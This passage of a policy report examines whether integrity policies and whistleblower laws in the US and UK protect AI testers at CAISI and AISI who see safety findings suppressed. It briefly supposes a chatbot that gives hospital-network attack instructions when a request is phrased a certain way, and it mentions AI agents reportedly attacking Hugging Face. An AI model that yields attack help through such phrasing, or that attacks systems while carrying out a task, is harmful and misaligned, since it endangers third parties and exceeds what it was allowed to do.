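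Another British institute, the Alan Turing Institute, did come under open pressure. It is the national institute for data science and AI, a charity that gets most of its core funding from the government and has no role in testing frontier models for ministers. In July 2025 Kyle wrote to its chair, asking the institute to concentrate on defence and national security and suggesting that this might need different leaders. He also indicated that its long-term funding could depend on the changes. Its chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her resignation in September.

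Kyle was not reacting to a particular finding, and the institute already had internal critics of its management. But he gave his reasons in a letter, whereas Burns was abruptly asked to resign and had to infer why. Kyle's letter became public within days, so staff, journalists and members of Parliament could argue about his reasons.

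## Would the protections that climate scientists relied on work for AI officials?

When NASA's press office tried to silence James Hansen in 2005, he relied on his reputation, a newspaper's interest and NASA's founding statute. Governments have since written more rules, and an official at CAISI or AISI who thinks managers are burying a result could cite several of them. Most of these rules give strong protection only when the official could lawfully make the finding public.

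### Scientific integrity policies

Under NASA's 2006 policy, scientists may talk to reporters about their work and give personal views if they make clear they aren't speaking for the agency. In December 2010 John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, sent other agencies a memorandum asking for similar rules. It barred press officers from asking scientists to alter their findings. Scientists could discuss their official work with journalists after coordinating with a supervisor and the press office, so a slow press office could still delay them. The memorandum gave scientists no rights they could enforce in court.

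CAISI's staff work under NIST's version of these rules and a 2008 Commerce Department order on public communications. The order covers research that scientists would ordinarily publish, and managers may not block that research because of its policy implications. But the order excludes anything classified, proprietary or restricted by statute. A CAISI scientist could rely on it to publish a paper about designing cyber tests, but probably not to publish the score of an unreleased model lent by a company.

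Commerce Department officials can also break scientific integrity rules with little consequence. In September 2019 President Trump said that Hurricane Dorian threatened Alabama, and federal forecasters there contradicted him. NOAA, part of the department, then issued an unsigned statement criticising the forecasters. Outside reviewers found in 2020 that NOAA's acting head, Neil Jacobs, and its communications director had broken the agency's scientific integrity policy. Jacobs faced no known penalty, and in 2025 the Senate confirmed him to lead NOAA. The department's inspector general found that Commerce officials had driven the statement, but NOAA's policy didn't cover them. CAISI has the same problem, since the reported order to stop publishing came from the White House, and NIST's policy can't bind the national cyber director.

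Trump's May 2025 executive order "Restoring Gold Standard Science" set aside the integrity policies that agencies had adopted under President Biden and restored the versions in force on 19 January 2021 until agencies wrote new ones. Two of the order's requirements would help a CAISI scientist contest the instruction to stop publishing. Agencies must publish the data and analysis behind findings that strongly affect public policy or business decisions, unless the law forbids it, and their new policies must make room for dissenting views.

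But the order also requires each agency head to choose a senior political appointee to handle alleged violations, correct the science and refer employees for discipline. Philip Cooney, who edited the climate reports, was also a political appointee. The order criticises agencies for using a climate scenario with very high emissions, and it discourages reliance on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" assumptions. An appointee could apply that phrase to almost any forecast of AI catastrophe. A measured test result is harder to dismiss this way, but the order requires science to be reproducible, and few people outside the company that owns a closed model can reproduce a test on it.

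### American whistleblower law

Rick Piltz, who worked in the office that coordinated federal climate research, made Cooney's edits public. He resigned in March 2005 and gave the edited drafts to the *New York Times*, which reported on them that June. Cooney resigned within days. Whistleblower law mattered little, because Piltz had already left and the drafts weren't secret.

An official who wants to stay in government needs the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989. It bars agencies from punishing employees for disclosing what they reasonably believe is evidence of lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, abuse of authority, or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". In 2012 Congress extended the Act to disclosures about censorship of research and technical information, if the censorship causes or hides one of those problems. This is the closest American law comes to protecting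 people who expose suppression.

The Act doesn't protect a disclosure to the press or public if the law specifically prohibits it, or if an executive order requires the information to be kept secret for national defence or foreign affairs. The Supreme Court explained the first exception in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015). Robert MacLean was a federal air marshal whose agency warned marshals of a possible hijacking plot in July 2003, then cancelled their assignments on flights that needed an overnight hotel. He told a reporter about the cancellations, members of Congress objected, and the agency reversed the decision. The agency dismissed him in 2006 for revealing sensitive security information, which its regulations prohibited.

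The Court ruled for MacLean by seven votes to two. It held that only a statute can remove the protection, and that a statute telling an agency to write secrecy regulations does not itself prohibit disclosure. So neither an instruction from the national cyber director nor NIST's rule about reviewing op-eds can remove it. The ruling came almost nine years after MacLean lost his job.

The Trade Secrets Act is a bigger obstacle. Federal employees who disclose a company's confidential business information without legal authority can lose their jobs and go to prison for up to a year. The Act covers what officials learn by examining a company's affairs, if it relates to the company's trade secrets, processes or operations. Courts would probably accept the Act as the specific ban that *MacLean* requires, because Congress wrote the prohibition itself and listed the kinds of information covered.

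Whether it covers every test result is less clear. It would cover a model's parameters or the design of its safeguards. But a finding that the model helped testers break into a simulated hospital network is the government's own work, though the testers got it by examining the company's product. If the agreement were a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the law would allow officials to keep joint results confidential but not require them to. Under the reasoning in *MacLean*, that permission alone shouldn't strip a whistleblower of protection. No court appears to have decided the question for AI tests, so an official who relied on this argument would be taking a serious risk.

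The safer routes are confidential. The Act protects disclosures to an agency's inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation against federal employees, even when the information is classified or belongs to a company. It also protects disclosures to Congress, except for some classified information. But the official can't be sure how vigorously anyone will investigate. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025 and the head of the Office of Special Counsel the following month. NASA's inspector general supported Hansen's account, but more than two years after Hansen went to the press.

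These protections mainly cover federal employees and job applicants. A separate law protects employees of government contractors who report to Congress, inspectors general and certain officials, but not those who go to journalists. CAISI also takes guest researchers, and those paid by a university might fall outside both laws.

### British law and the Civil Service Code

AISI's staff are civil servants, and the Civil Service Code is their nearest equivalent to a scientific integrity policy. They must base their advice on evidence and "must not ignore inconvenient facts". An official who thinks a manager has broken the Code can complain internally and then to the Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator that can investigate and make recommendations. If that fails, officials who can't accept their instructions are expected to resign. The Code also forbids unauthorised disclosure.

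The Code protects advice to ministers more than it protects publication. If AISI told ministers about a dangerous model and they decided to keep the finding secret, an AISI official might have no grounds for complaint under the Code. The official would have a much stronger complaint if a manager removed the finding from the ministers' briefing.

The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who reveal a crime, a breach of a legal duty, a danger to health or safety, or an attempt to conceal any of these. It protects disclosures to an employer most readily. Someone who goes to the press must normally have raised the matter internally first, or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up, and the disclosure must be reasonable in the circumstances. Whether it is reasonable depends partly on whether it breaks a duty of confidence that the employer owes to someone else, and AISI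 almost certainly owes such duties to AI companies.

The 1998 Act doesn't protect a disclosure if making it is an offence. This matters for AI testing because an official whose disclosure breaches the Official Secrets Act can lose employment protection as well as face prosecution. When the House of Lords rejected a public interest defence in *R v Shayler* (2002), it reasoned that the former MI5 officer could have asked for permission to disclose his concerns and, if his superiors refused, challenged the refusal in court. An AISI official could try the same route, but a judge might take months to decide and would probably give considerable weight to the government's view of the danger.

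British civil servants can win whistleblowing claims when the disclosure isn't an offence. Josie Stewart, a Foreign Office official, gave the BBC information about the government's handling of the 2021 evacuation from Afghanistan. The Foreign Office withdrew her security clearance and then dismissed her. In February 2025, more than three years after the leak, an employment tribunal ruled that the law protected her disclosure and that the dismissal was unfair.

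### A buried test result

Suppose a government tester finds that a chatbot already on sale will give working instructions for attacking hospital networks if the user phrases the request in a certain way. The company hasn't fixed the problem, and a manager removes the finding from a report without giving a reason. The tester's safest first step in either country is to ask in writing who made the decision, why, and whether anyone has classified the result. The answers determine which row of the table applies.

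| Status of the result | CAISI official | AISI official |
|---|---|---|
| Classified | Protected with the inspector general or Special Counsel, sometimes with Congress; no protection for going to the press | Internal complaint, then the Civil Service Commission; no protection for going to the press if that is an offence |
| Confidential to the company | Protected with the inspector general, Special Counsel or Congress; probably no protection for going to the press | Internal routes first; possible protection for going to the press, if reasonable |
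| Neither | Protected even with the press, if the danger is specific or the decision broke the law | Possible protection for going to the press, under the same conditions as above |

If a test result is classified, an American tester can formally challenge the classification as well as complain to the inspector general. The Whistleblower Protection Act also covers disclosing the result to Congress if the head of a non-intelligence agency classified it and it reveals no intelligence sources or methods. That provision doesn't apply if the National Security Agency classified the result, and the June 2026 executive order gave that agency a leading role in testing.

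Congress might not learn of the result any other way. Hickok (2026) observes in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the June order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives Congress's audit office no role. The tester also risks losing a security clearance. Under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, the board that hears federal employees' appeals can't review whether the agency was right to revoke one.

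The results are most likely to be company-confidential, because CAISI and AISI test closed models under agreements with developers. In that case, the British official may have more freedom than the American to go to the press. No general British statute makes it a crime for civil servants to reveal a company's secrets, although the Official Secrets Act could apply if the disclosure would help someone commit a crime. The official could say that the chatbot had a serious weakness without repeating the wording that exposes it. In the United States, even that might break the Trade Secrets Act, so the American official should go to the inspector general or a congressional committee first. A committee could then ask for the result without the official having to testify in public.

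Results that are neither classified nor confidential usually come from open-weight models, since anyone can download one without signing an agreement. American law protects officials who disclose such results to the press, but not every alarming prediction would qualify. In 2010, a federal appeals court said judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen, and how serious it would be. The case concerned Teresa Chambers, the head of the US Park Police, whom the Park Service dismissed in 2004 after she told the *Washington Post* that staff shortages were making parks and roads less safe. She won her job back in 2011.

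The hospital finding would have a good chance under that test, because it identifies the victims and the attack already works. A forecast that AI will escape human control within ten years would have a much smaller chance. American testers therefore have the clearest right to speak publicly about open-weight models, and most of the best ones are Chinese. Officials have also been most willing to let CAISI write about those models.

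### How the 2026 events became public

No named government whistleblower exposed the events at CAISI in 2026. In May, Reuters found through its own review of the website that the announcement of new testing agreements had disappeared, according to Republic World's *US Commerce Dept. Quietly Deletes AI Security Testing Deal*. The link led to an error message and later redirected to CAISI's home page. The Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources then revealed the instruction to stop publishing and who had ordered the removal. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press about the informal reporting to the White House.

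On 26 June, 17 days after the Journal's story, Senator Ted Budd wrote to Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. In the text released by Sen. Budd's office (2026), he cited only that story as evidence of the halt. He accepted that the NSA's expertise was critical, praised CAISI's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek, and asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". Three weeks after the letter, CAISI published its assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2. The letter may have helped, but the administration might have made an exception for Chinese models anyway.

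On 3 August, after the government had restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, five Senate Democrats asked how officials decide to limit access to advanced models and gave them 30 days to reply. They requested an unclassified answer with "a classified annex if necessary", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. This format is also sensible for CAISI's test results, because it stops officials from withholding a whole document over one secret detail. Democrats were still pressing for the testing framework two months later, as Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*.

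On 13 August Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, partly about Chinese models. House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026) describes his concern that CAISI had stopped publishing information about the models' propaganda and censorship. Khanna (2026) quoted CAISI's July findings on the cyber abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3, so he knew that some reports were still appearing. If he was right about the propaganda tests, even the work most useful to the administration's case against China had become narrower. A shortage of staff might explain that better than political censorship.

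These members could ask questions but couldn't force anyone to answer. In an August letter to Kratsios about a different programme, House Science Committee Democrats (2026) acknowledged that, as the minority, they "lack the ability to compel" testimony. That will change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers and their committee chairs can seek subpoenas. Hansen's allies had to wait for a similar change of control. The House committee that published the count of Cooney's edits began its inquiry under a Republican chairman, but Democrats held the 2007 hearings and wrote the report.

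### The information lawsuit

On 7 August 2026 the campaign group Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for records about the government's testing framework, and on 1 September it sued. According to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), it wanted the framework itself, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the scheme. It did not ask for CAISI's test results. The Commerce agency named in Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) is the bureau that handles export controls, and NIST is not a defendant. Even if Protect Democracy won completely, the records it received would therefore not show what CAISI found in any model.

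In September the two sides agreed to narrow the request to four categories of documents. On 30 October the White House cyber office replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from a small AI news site, describes the list of records. It included the seven-page framework, dated 31 July, and a draft executive order that the government identified as the record covering its legal authority. The other 28 records, totalling 46 pages, were messages to AI companies about which "trusted partners" could have early access to a model.

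The office gave several reasons, including national security, confidential business information and legal privilege. Some may be sound. Lists of partners, for example, could reveal a company's customers. The claim about the framework is harder to assess. The June order classifies the benchmarking process but, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out, not the voluntary framework. To use the national security exemption, the government must show that someone properly classified the document. No court is known to have ruled on that claim.

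The lawsuit has still been useful because it made the government confirm that the framework exists, give its date and length, and commit to legal reasons that a judge can test. Officials never had to defend the reported instruction to CAISI, so they provided none of this for it. A better target for the next request would be CAISI's report on one older closed American model. NIST would then have to say how much of the report was classified or confidential and release any parts it could reasonably separate from the rest.

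### Has an AI official spoken as Hansen did?

No serving official at CAISI or AISI is known to have said publicly, under their own name, that someone suppressed a finding. Paul Christiano of CAISI and Geoffrey Irving of AISI have given their views on the danger of losing control of AI, but neither is reported to have complained about interference. Collin Burns and Chris Fall, the two directors who left CAISI in 2026, are not known to have made such a complaint either.

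The best-known resignation of 2026 was at a company. In September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and said publicly that his employer and OpenAI cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. Two senators demanded information from OpenAI that week. Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* reports that lawmakers appeared to be responding partly to Coxon, though in their requests the senators cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Coxon could describe his employers' attitudes without revealing a government secret.

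Hansen's account was easier to judge because he gave his name. Readers knew his record, NASA had to respond to specific claims, and he later testified before Congress. Nobody can question the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources in the same way. Some may have been CAISI's allies in the dispute over who controls testing, which would give them a reason to describe Cairncross's instruction in the worst light. Their account is still broadly credible, because the missing web page and the lack of reports on American models are consistent with it.

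The lack of a named complaint is only weak evidence that nobody has suppressed anything. CAISI is small, so managers could easily guess who had spoken. An official may also have complained to the inspector general, which the public wouldn't necessarily know. Or the staff may see the dispute as one about control, with no suppressed finding worth risking a job for.

Recent climate cases give AI officials little encouragement to speak out. Joel Clement, a senior official at the Interior Department, worked on the danger that warming posed to Alaska Native villages. In June 2017 the department moved him to an office that collects payments from oil and gas companies. He filed a whistleblower complaint and described the transfer in the *Washington Post* under his own name, then resigned that October. The department's inspector general later examined his transfer and those of other senior staff,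 but could not determine whether the department had followed the law because the officials who made the decisions had not documented their reasons.
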